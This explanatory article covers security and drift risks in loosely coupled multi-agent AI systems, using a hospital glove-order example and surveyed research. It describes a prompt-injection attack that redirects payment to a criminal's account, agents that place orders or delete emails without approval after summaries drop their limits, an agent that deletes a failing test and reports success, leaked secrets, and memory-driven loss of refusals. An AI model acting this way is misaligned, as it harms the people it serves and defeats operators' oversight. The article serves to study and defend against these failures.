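# Security and stability risks of loosely coupled multi-agent AI systems

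## What is a loosely coupled system of AI agents?

A loosely coupled system of AI agents is a group of agents that run and change separately, often under different owners, but still affect one another through messages, shared files or shared infrastructure. Researchers in distributed artificial intelligence were already describing multi-agent systems as loosely coupled networks of problem solvers in 1989. Most agents that companies now deploy use a large language model, take instructions in ordinary prose, and can edit code, send email or spend money. Some failures arise inside a single agent, while others arise between agents, when one agent's mistake becomes another's input or an attacker reaches one agent through another.

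### Agents, links and an order file

An agent is a language model running in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps: the agent plans how to make progress on a task, acts with whatever tools it has, and observes the outcome. Ordinary software turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. A fixed sequence of prompts has no such loop, so on this definition it is not an agent. The report uses "plan" to mean only that the model produces output that we would call planning if a person produced it.

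A multi-agent system is two or more agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge. Two running copies of the same agent, each with its own working context, count as two agents. A link is any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a message, a call to another program or a shared file.

Suppose a hospital buys gloves with the help of three agents. The hospital runs a purchasing agent, which places orders. A supplier runs a sales agent, which quotes prices and arranges delivery. The hospital also rents a payments agent from a payments company to pay the bills. All three agents can open one order file, a table with a row for each order and columns for item, quantity, unit price, total, bank account and status. The purchasing agent adds a row for 400 boxes of gloves. The sales agent fills in the unit price, the total and the account number. If the unit price is within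 the hospital's limit, the purchasing agent changes the status to "approved". The payments agent opens the file every minute and pays the total on any approved row.

The sales agent never messages the payments agent, but the file links them, because the number the sales agent enters there determines how much money leaves the hospital's account. The file is a shared environment, meaning a medium that several agents can read or change. (Reid and colleagues use the word "substrate", and include networks, protocols and marketplaces.) A handoff is the point at which one agent passes work, information or authority to another. The word "approved" is a handoff of all three.

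Agents from a company called Pactum already negotiate with suppliers on behalf of the retailer Walmart, within limits that Walmart sets. The suppliers' negotiators are still human, but Reid and colleagues regard using agents on both sides as a near-term extension of this system.

### Two meanings of "loose"

Software engineers and accident researchers both talk about loose coupling, and they mean different things by it.

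Engineers call two components loosely coupled when each depends little on the other's internals, so that a team can replace one without rewriting the other. The glove system is very loosely coupled in this sense. The supplier could replace the model behind its sales agent overnight, and the hospital's agents would keep reading the same columns. Standards for communication between agents are designed for loose coupling. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, one of these standards, the A2A protocol, assumes that the agent at the other end is opaque, meaning that the party communicating with it has no access to its tools, memory, model or plan. That party receives an "Agent Card" (who the agent is, what it can do, how to reach it and how to log in), a task identifier, and the states the task passes through.

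The other meaning comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose theory of accidents grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Accidents, Normal* (2001), Perrow describes loosely coupled systems as having slack. A university is loosely coupled because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher, students can take many courses in a different order, and a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can isolate a failed component before it brings down others. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) similarly describes a loosely coupled system as one that can absorb a failure without destabilising, whereas a change in one part of a tightly coupled system quickly alters the rest. Perrow treats coupling as separate from complexity, and his claim that some accidents are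 unavoidable applies only to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.

His list of traits fits the glove order easily.

| Perrow's trait | Loosely coupled version | Tightly coupled version |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Payment waits a day after approval | Payment follows within a minute |
| Sequence | The hospital can inspect the gloves before or after paying | Payment always comes first |
| Method | Staff can also order by telephone | Every order goes through the file |
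| Slack in supplies | The storeroom holds two months of gloves | Gloves arrive on the day they run out |
| Substitutes | A second supplier can take the order | Only one supplier can use the file |

With a payments agent that pays within a minute, the system belongs in the right-hand column for delay, however loose its software is. The two properties can even work against each other. The payments agent has no view of how the sales agent arrived at a total, so it has little to check the total against. The same ignorance that makes the sales agent easy to replace lets a wrong number through. (The reverse combination is possible too. Take two programs with so much code in common that neither can change without the other, and let their output sit on a clerk's desk until Friday. They are tight in the engineer's sense and loose in Perrow's.)

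Separate ownership tends to tighten the coupling further, in Perrow's sense. Reid and colleagues point out that once an agent has committed its owner to a deal with another organisation, the owner cannot reverse the deal alone. The owner has to ask the other organisation to cooperate, start a contract dispute or go to court, all of which take days or months. By then, the supplier's agent may have long since acted on the deal, since it can book a delivery van within seconds.

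### Security, stability and safe parts

The glove order could go wrong if the sales agent misreads the quantity. The hospital wants 400 boxes, which cost $2,000 at the supplier's usual price of $5 a box. But the supplier packs its gloves in cartons of ten boxes, and the sales agent reads the 400 in the quantity column as cartons. It enters the usual price per box and a total of $20,000 for 4,000 boxes. The purchasing agent approves the row because $5 is below the hospital's limit of $6, and the payments agent pays the $20,000 because the row is approved.

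Nobody attacked anything. This is a failure of stability: the system departs from what its owners intended without an adversary causing it. Now suppose that a criminal plants a sentence in an online product description, telling any agent that reads it to enter a different bank account number. The sales agent reads the description and obeys, the price is still under the limit, and the hospital's money goes to the criminal. This is a failure of security, because an adversary causes it. (The technique is prompt injection, text from an outside source that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction.)

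The distinction between an attack and an accident such as the carton mix-up matters for defence, because only an attacker looks for the weakest point and tries again after a repair. But both failures pass through the same file, get past the same check on the unit price and lead to the same payment, so they can be hard to tell apart from inside the system. According to Reid and colleagues, agents in open settings lose the ability to distinguish a confused counterpart from a hostile one.

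Of the three agents in the carton case, one could fairly blame the purchasing agent, which should have multiplied 400 by $5 and noticed that the total was wrong. A hospital that had made this mistake once would add the check, but the next mismatch might be in the delivery date or the currency. Even where organisations agree on a fixed form, a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things to each side. Testing the purchasing agent by itself won't reveal which check is missing, because the fault appears only when that agent interacts with another organisation's.

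Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". They consider the easiest case, in which one organisation controls every agent. For example, a human-resources agent might process a new employee, then hand over to an IT agent for access and a finance agent for payroll. They give two main reasons for their claim. Groups of agents can fail in ways that a lone agent cannot, for instance by persuading one another to agree on something false. Groups can also amplify the failures of a single agent, as when one agent invents a fact and the next relies on it. The idea predates language models. Dulac and colleagues wrote about engineering in general that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between parts that all work.

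The claim is hard to dispute logically, since one counterexample is enough, but experiments are needed to show how often it causes problems in practice. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) go further and hypothesise that even perfect alignment of each agent cannot prevent failure when feedback, network shape and collective incentives dominate behaviour. *EAIR* (2026), a paper on interaction risks among agents inside companies, cites an empirical study of fifteen group-level risks, including conformity and collusion-like coordination. The study found that these risks arise with "non-trivial frequency" and that existing safeguards on individual agents do not prevent them.

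Reid and colleagues largely accept that human purchasing departments also make mistakes such as ordering the wrong number of gloves, and that firms have managed these for centuries by limiting each clerk's authority and separating the person who orders from the person who pays. They think organisations should extend these practices to agents. But they also think agents differ from human staff in three ways: agents can pass a failure along faster than a person can step in, hundreds of identical copies can share one design flaw, and the threat of dismissal has no effect on an agent.

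The most widely used vocabulary for these risks comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes three types of failure: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate although we want them to compete. Seven risk factors can lead to these failures: information asymmetries, network effects (a small change in the agents or their connections transforms the group's behaviour), selection pressures, destabilising dynamics such as feedback loops, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group has), and multi-agent security. The carton mix-up is miscoordination if the hospital and supplier both just want the right gloves delivered, but it is closer to conflict if the supplier gains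 from shipping too many.

### Who governs the agents

What the hospital can do about its gloves depends on who controls the other agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

In the first tier, singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. If the gloves came from the hospital's own warehouse and one IT department ran all three agents, that department could read every log, add a column for units, and switch off the whole system if necessary. It would trust the agents because it knew where they came from. This tier includes help-desk agents that sort a company's IT requests and coding agents that work on a company's private code.

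The second tier is federated governance, in which several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. The participants may write the rules together, or an intermediary such as an online marketplace may set them. The rules cover contractual matters, such as liability and how to settle disputes, and technical ones, such as message formats and a shared way to identify agents. The hospital now controls its own agent but not the supplier's, and needs the marketplace to define "quantity" for everybody. Reid and colleagues give a similar example. A buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than $10,000. The bug is the buyer's own, but the deal binds another company, so the practical remedy is the marketplace's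 dispute process.

The third tier is open environments, where no common authority vouches for either side. For example, the hospital's agent might find a glove seller on the web. The hospital may not know who owns the seller's agent, or whether it is dealing with an agent at all, so it has to distrust the seller by default. It can limit what its own agent may do, or join voluntary identity and reputation schemes, which Reid and colleagues consider largely immature. Payment systems are more developed. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders authorise an agent to complete a purchase and lets the merchant see that an agent made it.

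An organisation enters a tier by choosing where to deploy its agents, not by making them more capable. It can also enter one by accident. For example, a hospital that emails its orders to a human salesperson has a first-tier system. If the salesperson hands the inbox to an agent, the system is no longer first-tier, and the hospital may not be told.

### How organisations used agents in mid-2026

Systems like the glove example were still unusual in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. They had not yet seen an organisation deliberately link agents across several business functions. The sample is small (they thank ten people by name for advice on industry practice), and they call the result a snapshot of a fast-moving field.

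Most agents inside organisations were productivity tools, such as coding assistants, research assistants and schedulers. The main exception to the rule that agents were not deliberately connected was coding tools, some of which start several worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. Otherwise, agents working for different employees interacted through shared documents, calendars and codebases. The typical link is therefore more like the order file than a direct message. Organisations can easily overlook such links, because a shared calendar doesn't look like a connection between two AI systems.

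Customer-facing agents had much narrower jobs, such as extracting data from submitted forms or answering queries from a handbook. Some of these systems had several stages, with one agent routing a query to a specialist. But the first agent typically handed the query over once, with the full original request, and often only one agent was active at a time. This leaves little room for misunderstanding between agents, though it also gives up much of the flexibility that makes agents attractive.

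Consumers were less cautious than companies. Open-source agents such as OpenClaw, released in January 2026, pursue open-ended requests across the web, and private users can run them without a compliance department's approval. These agents had begun to act as customers of the narrow service agents that companies had built for human customers.

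## Why does an agent's behaviour drift after it is deployed?

Drift is a gradual, unplanned departure of an agent's behaviour from what its operators intended. An agent's behaviour depends on its model and on everything the model reads before acting: its instructions, the session record, any notes it has saved, and whatever its tools return. All of these can change after deployment. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo et al., 2025) treats drift as a problem inherent to agents. An agent with a memory keeps adapting, whereas a language model on its own learns nothing between requests.

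Restarting an agent means closing its session and opening a new one with the original instructions and an empty record. This removes drift that comes from the session record, but most other kinds remain.

| What changes | How fast | Does a restart undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| The session record grows | Over tens of steps | Yes |
| A summary replaces the record | At once, whenever the record fills up | Yes, if the operator supplies the full instructions again |
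| Saved memories | Within a few dozen tasks, or after one incident | No, someone has to delete the memories |
| Tools, prompts and workflows that the agent writes | From the next time it uses them | No, someone has to restore the old versions |
| The model's weights, through further training | Gradually, over many training steps | No, someone has to reload the old weights |
| The model, through replacement | At once | No |
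| External tools and data | At once, when their owner changes them | No |
| Other agents' behaviour | Varies | No, because the other agents keep what they have learned |

### Drift, learning and chance

Language models pick their words partly at random, so an agent can treat two identical orders differently without having changed. Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent overlooks, on average, 5 of every 100 wrong prices. By chance, that count would vary with a standard deviation of about √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 2.2. Eight oversights in the next 100 wrong prices could easily be chance, but 20 would be almost seven standard deviations above the average, and the hospital should conclude that something has changed.

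A change in an agent's behaviour is drift, rather than legitimate adaptation, if the operators don't want it or wouldn't want it if they knew about it. For example, if a hospital's purchasing agent starts multiplying quantity by price before it approves a row, its behaviour has changed, but in a way the hospital would welcome. No amount of data about the agent's behaviour is therefore enough to determine whether a change is drift.

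Performance scores can even point the wrong way. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a customer-service agent that saved its past cases along with the customers' ratings. They tested its safety every ten rounds for a hundred rounds. It behaved steadily until some point between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on it associated refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed. By the only measure the agent had, it was getting better. (This change was also sudden, so "gradual" describes drift in general and not every case of it.)

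Agents can also lose old abilities as they learn new ones. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports this in agents that revise their own workflows, skills, memories or models, and says developers tend to miss it because they measure only progress on new tasks. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that a benchmark can record every update and still miss drift, because the criterion for selecting updates may itself have changed.

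### Does a long session crowd out the instructions?

An agent's instructions sit at the top of a record that keeps growing. The simplest theory of drift is that the model gives them less attention as the record gets longer. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested this theory in a stock-trading simulation.

In the experiment, an agent manages a fund and has one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. It then receives emails and news articles that push it towards a competing goal, such as profit, but never directly order it to change course. The drift score is the share of the budget that goes into suitable stocks in an undisturbed run minus the share under pressure. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds and subtracted the matching baseline each time, which reduces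 the influence of chance and of the model's ordinary habits.

They tested four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Under pressure, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a plain instruction to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with a plain instruction to minimise emissions. Telling the agent emphatically that its assigned goal was its only goal reduced drift in every case.

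In a harder test, agents were told to pursue profit for a while and then go back to cutting emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made the wrong investments in 240 runs. Agents were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones, so much of the drift consisted of keeping the old stocks.

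To find the cause of drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift fell sharply for nearly every model, so distance from the instructions could not explain much of it. They then restored the messages the agent had received but replaced its own past replies with gibberish, and drift increased with the number of gibberish replies. The agents seem to have been imitating their own history more than forgetting their instructions, but Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

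If imitation is the cause, a model that doesn't drift on its own should start to drift when it takes over the record of an agent that did. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) tested this with models from 2025. Working from their own records, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of the same pressure. They then took over a 30-step record in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and continued it for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and after a 32-step detour towards another goal, only GPT-5.1 did.

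The effect depends heavily on the task. When Menon and colleagues repeated the experiments with a simulated emergency room queue, nearly all the models recovered. The finding still matters for any system where one agent hands its record to another, because a model that passes every test with a clean record may do worse with a record from somebody else's agent.

In another of the experiments, the researchers rewrote the agent's instructions after 15 steps but left the record in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. An operator who corrects a drifting agent's instructions should probably discard the record too.

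### Rules that disappear from summaries

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When the record approaches that limit, the agent's software uses a model to summarise it, discards the original and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction.

*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes compaction from the fading of attention in a long record. The model can still read a rule that has faded, but not one that the summary left out. The agent may never notice the omission because, as *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out, it is unlikely to search for text it doesn't know is missing. The summary's wording can also change which matters look settled and how cautious the agent is.

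In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) counted the rules that agents' summaries omitted. The agents had to rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no internet, and no merely wrapping the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93. Each summary drew on the previous one, so omitted rules did not return. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51, although both had explicit instructions from the software to preserve constraints.

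The same researchers looked at 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. The summaries lost 6.2% of the users' requests for features but 36.8% of their instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can work out what it is building by rereading its files, but an instruction such as "don't touch the payroll folder" may appear only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues suspect that models keep what they need to continue the task, and lose prohibitions because those are needed only to continue it correctly.

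An agent can start breaking a rule when that rule is lost from its context. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent, built on the open model gpt-oss-120b, that was supposed to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had omitted the rule. Repeating the rule immediately after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13.

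Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the cause in a larger experiment at the Chinese company Tencent, reported in *The Missing Boundary*. They gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, ordinary office and engineering tasks. They varied whether the summary kept the limits on the agent's authority and whether the agent had a tool it could use to exceed them. Agents with the tool exceeded the limits in 9% of runs when the summary kept them and 55% when it omitted them. Without the tool, agents couldn't exceed the limits even when the summary omitted them. Urgent wording in the task made a much smaller difference.

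In a follow-up on four of the tasks, agents overstepped their limits in 87% of runs when the summary omitted those limits, and in none when the summary kept them. One task was similar to the glove order. An agent had to prepare a purchase from a vendor but wait for approval before placing the binding order. It placed the order without approval in 80% of runs when the summary omitted this requirement, and in none when the summary kept it.

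Ying and colleagues omitted the limits on purpose, so these percentages measure how often agents overstep once a limit is missing, not how often they do so in ordinary use. Salle and colleagues show that limits also go missing without deliberate removal, but their agents began to cheat before the first compaction, so forgotten rules cannot explain why the cheating started. The email experiment comes closest to connecting this kind of loss to overstepping, since a model wrote the summaries and the deletions followed, but it covers only one model and one task.

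### Memories, tools and training

Many agents save notes about finished tasks and look them up when a similar task arrives. These notes survive a restart, and they can make an agent less safe even if every note is harmless.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents built on seven models responded to harmful requests after collecting memories only from harmless tasks. On a test with a web browser, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 23% of harmful requests, up from 17%, and GPT-4o carried out 50%, up from 37%. All seven models became less safe on all three tests. When the agents kept adding memories as they worked, their safety declined early and did not recover, and it kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

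The increase in the harmful share came from the content of the memories rather than from a longer, more distracting prompt. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of equal length, the share fell almost to its starting level (38% for GPT-4o, against 51% with memories in that experiment). A note about a successful task describes how to get something done, and many such notes together encourage the agent to act where it should refuse. Saving examples of refusals as well reduced the harm, but the agents then also refused harmless tasks.

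Shao and colleagues found a much steeper drop in the refusal rate of a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. After three rounds of saving strategies from ordinary programming tasks, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful requests, down from 99.4%. Telling it to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised the rate to only 66.9%.

Agents can also write their own tools. In 25 test cases, Shao and colleagues gave an agent a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, then a similar but riskier one, such as unpacking an archive built to write files outside the chosen folder. The agent often reused the tool from the harmless task without adding a safety check, or wrote a sound tool and then applied it carelessly. An average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely across eight models.

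The arrangement of an agent's steps can also drift. Shao and colleagues let a program redesign an agent's workflow for 20 rounds, guided only by scores on coding problems. The winning design produced three answers and picked one. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% after the redesign. The selection step could favour the most detailed answer, which was also the most harmful when the request was for malicious code.

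Further training changes an agent most deeply because it alters the model's weights. Shao and colleagues tested models that set themselves coding problems and trained on the solutions. The models' safety declined gradually over 200 training steps, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training then raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training. The operator's best hope of reversing such a decline is a saved copy of the old weights.

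The experiments in this group mostly use models from 2025 or earlier, and the sizes of the effects may not carry over to newer ones. The mechanism is more likely to carry over, because it requires only that an agent learns from a record of its successes and that the record leaves out what the agent should have refused.

### Changes outside the agent

Sometimes an agent's behaviour changes because its surroundings did. The operator or a supplier may replace the underlying model, and the new one can react differently to the same prompts and software. Salle and colleagues give a small-scale example of how a setup that suits one model can fail with another. When a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced research papers about as well as before, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43. A better model does not necessarily remove old drift either, as Menon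 and colleagues showed with their borrowed records.

An agent's behaviour can change because the external tools it uses change, even if the agent itself does not. For example, if the supplier started listing prices by the carton in its online catalogue, the purchasing agent would still read the same field and apply the same $6 limit, but it would reject every order. Restarting the agent would not help, because the change is in the catalogue.

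Other agents are harder to deal with because they may be adapting to the agent in question. Suppose the sales agent saves notes on which quotes the hospital accepts. It soon learns that the hospital accepts $5.90 a box as reliably as $5, and it gradually raises its quotes towards the limit. The hospital's glove bill rises by 18%, even though its purchasing agent behaves exactly as it did on its first day. Restarting the purchasing agent would not undo this, because the sales agent would still have its notes. Agents can also pick up rule-breaking from one another, a form of behavioural contagion.

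Fewer experiments have studied how agents adapt to each other over long periods than have studied single agents. The best-known attempt to describe drift in groups of agents is a simulation.

### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) divides drift into three types. In semantic drift, an agent's output moves away from the purpose of the task, as when a financial analyst agent gradually writes less about risk and more about opportunity. In coordination drift, agents get worse at working together. For example, an agent that assigns tasks may begin to favour some agents and neglect the specialists. In behavioural drift, an agent develops a strategy it did not use at the start, such as storing intermediate results in its chat history when it should use a memory tool.

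To measure all this, Rath proposes the Agent Stability Index, which combines twelve measures in four groups. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that behaviour matches the baseline perfectly. The index averages the three measures in each group, multiplies each average by the group's weight, and adds up the results:

ASI = 0.30 × (responses) + 0.25 × (tools) + 0.25 × (coordination) + 0.20 × (boundaries)

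The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. After that, the index covers a moving window of 50 interactions, and the alarm goes off when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

Suppose that after the carton mix-up, the purchasing agent saves a note telling it to look up the pack size and calculate the total before approving anything. It then opens the supplier's catalogue and a calculator for every order, and it sends back more rows with questions.

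| Group and weight | The three measures | Scores | Average | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses, 0.30 | Similar answers to similar inputs; similar reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy | 0.90, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.2400 |
| Tools, 0.25 | Choice of tools; their order; their settings | 0.55, 0.45, 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.1375 |
| Coordination, 0.25 | Agreement between agents; messages per handoff; keeping to roles | 0.80, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.2000 |
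| Boundaries, 0.20 | Length of output; types of error; human interventions | 0.70, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.1600 |

The weighted figures add up to 0.7375, which is below 0.75. Two more windows like this one will set off the alarm, even though the hospital wants all of these changes. The index measures distance from the first 20 interactions, so it counts useful learning as drift. It can also miss errors that were there from the start, because an agent that has misread boxes as cartons since its first order would look stable.

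Rath applied the index to 847 simulated workflows in office automation, finance and compliance, so none of the results were measured in working agents. Task success was 87.3% in the stable systems and 50.6% in the drifted ones, and drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Using three countermeasures together (pruning old history, sending work to stable agents, and showing agents examples from the baseline period) reduced drift by 81.5%.

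Some of the results also follow from how Rath set up the comparison. The drifted systems were those with an index below 0.70. Because the index includes the rate of human intervention, these systems were likely to need more of it (0.98 interventions per task, against 0.31). The paper is useful as a list of things to monitor, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast real systems deteriorate than the experiments with actual models, even though those experiments are narrow.

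### Constraint drift

A safety rule can get lost at more points when several agents share a job. One agent summarises the rule, another receives the summary along with a task, and a third calls a tool that was never given the rule. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this constraint drift, meaning that a safety rule loses its effect on the agents' behaviour, even if its wording survives.

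On this account, a rule has force when it is available to the agent as it acts, it is attached to the authority the agent is using, something can check the action's effects against it, and people can later reconstruct why the system allowed the action.

These examples come from coding agents. The instruction "Do not delete outside auth", where "auth" is a folder, becomes "clean up irrelevant files" as it passes through memory. During delegation, permission to inspect a system becomes permission to edit its live settings. A secret key ends up in a message between two agents, where no one is checking for leaks. A log records that an agent deleted a file but contains no evidence that anyone authorised it. An agent under pressure to succeed deletes a failing test, then reports that all tests pass.

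Li and colleagues support the idea with 4,979 recorded runs of multi-agent systems in healthcare, finance, law and business. Private information leaked into the final output in 27.2% of runs and into messages between agents in 68.8%. A filter on the final output reduced leaks there to 2.9% of runs but did not change the rate of leaks in messages. When the researchers also filtered messages and shared memory, the share of runs with any leak fell from 68.9% to 5.7%.

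This is strong evidence that checking only the final answer misses most leaks. It is weaker evidence of drift, because the figures show where information escaped, not whether a rule that once worked had stopped working. The researchers also applied their filters to old recordings, so they could not see how the agents would have reacted to having their messages censored.

### An exception that never expired

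The hospital's glove order shows how drift can make an agent vulnerable to attack. Suppose the hospital has added a rule that the purchasing agent must leave any row with a new bank account number pending until a clerk has telephoned the supplier. In March the supplier changes banks. Every open order now has a new account number, and after a morning on the telephone, the clerk tells the agent to accept the supplier's account changes until Friday.

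The agent saves a note that the supplier's account changes are fine, but the note doesn't say that this applies only until Friday. The summaries in Salle and colleagues' experiment left out prohibitions in much the same way. The clerk's judgement was reasonable for the week when the supplier was changing banks, but the note stays in place after that week, even if the agent is restarted.

In May a criminal uses prompt injection, as in the earlier example, to make the sales agent enter the criminal's account number. The purchasing agent finds its note and sees that the price is under $6, so it approves the row. A minute later the payments agent pays, because the row is marked "approved". That word used to mean that a clerk had checked any new account, but it no longer does.

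The purchasing agent had written the dangerous note itself from an honest instruction, so the criminal did not have to poison the agent's memory. The Agent Stability Index would probably have stayed high throughout, because the agent used the same tools in the same order. The hospital would not find the problem by testing a fresh copy of the agent either, because a fresh copy has no note and would hold the payment.

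## Does loose coupling contain failures or spread them?

Accident researchers usually recommend loose coupling to keep failures small, but many people who study AI agents worry that loosely connected agents pass errors along unnoticed. Both can be right, because a system can be loosely coupled in one respect and tightly coupled in another. The question matters most for cascades, in which one part's failure causes others to fail.

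### Why slack should contain a failure

*Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) defines a normal accident as one where everyone tries hard to be safe, but two or more failures interact unexpectedly and start a cascade. Complexity makes the interaction unexpected, and tight coupling lets the failures spread. Perrow thinks such accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties, although they may be rare.

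Three Mile Island had both. According to Ohio University's *Book Review* of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), two cooling pumps stopped and the emergency pumps started, but valves left closed after maintenance two days earlier blocked their flow. A relief valve then opened and stuck. A control panel light suggested that it had closed again, but the light only showed that the signal to close had been sent. All this happened within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valves, and coolant escaped through the stuck relief valve for 140 minutes.

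The word "approved" in the hospital's order file means that the purchasing agent changed the status, not that the order is correct. If the payments agent waited a day instead of a minute, a clerk could notice a $20,000 bill for gloves and stop the payment.

Slack also lets people improvise. A tightly coupled system survives only the failures its designers planned for. If the sales agent broke down, hospital staff could borrow gloves from another hospital, even if nobody had planned for this. Perrow recommends building complex systems as networks of modules, so that a failure in one doesn't bring down the rest. Weick (1988), in *Loose Coupling*, adds that loose ties help each part of an organisation adapt to local conditions.

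The theory has limits, though. Perrow doesn't count Chernobyl or Fukushima as normal accidents, because he blames them on bad management. He also estimated that only 10% of the roughly 3,000 events that nuclear plants reported each year were accidents, and that 5% to 10% of those, or 15 to 30 a year, were system accidents (his other term for normal accidents). *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies Perrow's theory to AI but also relays the objection that an inevitable accident can take longer to happen than the system will be in use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that applying the theory to a particular AI system requires an account of the interactions involved, not just the claim that the system is complex and tightly coupled.

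### Why loose links can spread a failure

Slack is useful only if someone notices the failure and can correct it. Reid and colleagues describe agents that had plenty of time and still didn't recover. The agents were in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although humans repeatedly told them there was no list. This is only one anecdote, but here the slack gave the mistake time to become established.

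In a loosely coupled system, often nobody sees the whole state. In the carton mix-up, the sales agent's records show that it is shipping 4,000 boxes, while the purchasing agent's records show that the hospital needs 400. Suppose the payments agent's records also show that the hospital has never spent more than $3,000 on gloves. A shipment of 4,000 boxes at $5 each, or $20,000, conflicts with both the hospital's need and its past spending, but no agent compares the three records.

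Messages in ordinary prose make this worse because an agent can accept almost anything as a valid message. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on in a sentence that doesn't mention the departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. If the chatbot had to fill in a form, the booking agent would see an empty field and ask. (A form doesn't solve everything, as the carton mix-up showed.)

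Checking the final result against the original request could catch many of these errors, but often no agent is assigned to do it. The booking agent did its job by booking a flight, and the agents in the glove order likewise complete only their own steps.

A system that passed such a check last week may fail it today. If the supplier replaces its sales agent without telling the hospital, the new agent may misread a column that the old one read correctly, and the hospital has no reason to retest the system.

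Each organisation can also take responsibility only for its own part of a transaction. The payments company may assume that the hospital checked the order, while the hospital assumes that the supplier did. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that divided responsibility can work well when everyone's role and power to intervene are clear. The hospital relies on this when one clerk places orders and another pays for them. Divided responsibility becomes a weakness when a necessary task is in no one's role, and such a gap is harder to find when each organisation can read only its own logs.

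### Interfaces, time and shared causes

These two arguments are mostly about different kinds of coupling. Software engineers already make part of the distinction. *Essential characteristics of the microservice architecture* (2023) separates design-time coupling, which affects how quickly developers can change a system, from runtime coupling, which affects whether the system stays available. For AI agents, it helps to distinguish three kinds:

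| Kind of coupling | What makes it tight | The glove order | How to loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfaces | Agents depend on one another's internals | Loose: the agents share only a file with six columns | Already loose |
| Time | Effects arrive before anyone can step in | Tight: payment follows approval within a minute | Hold each payment for a day |
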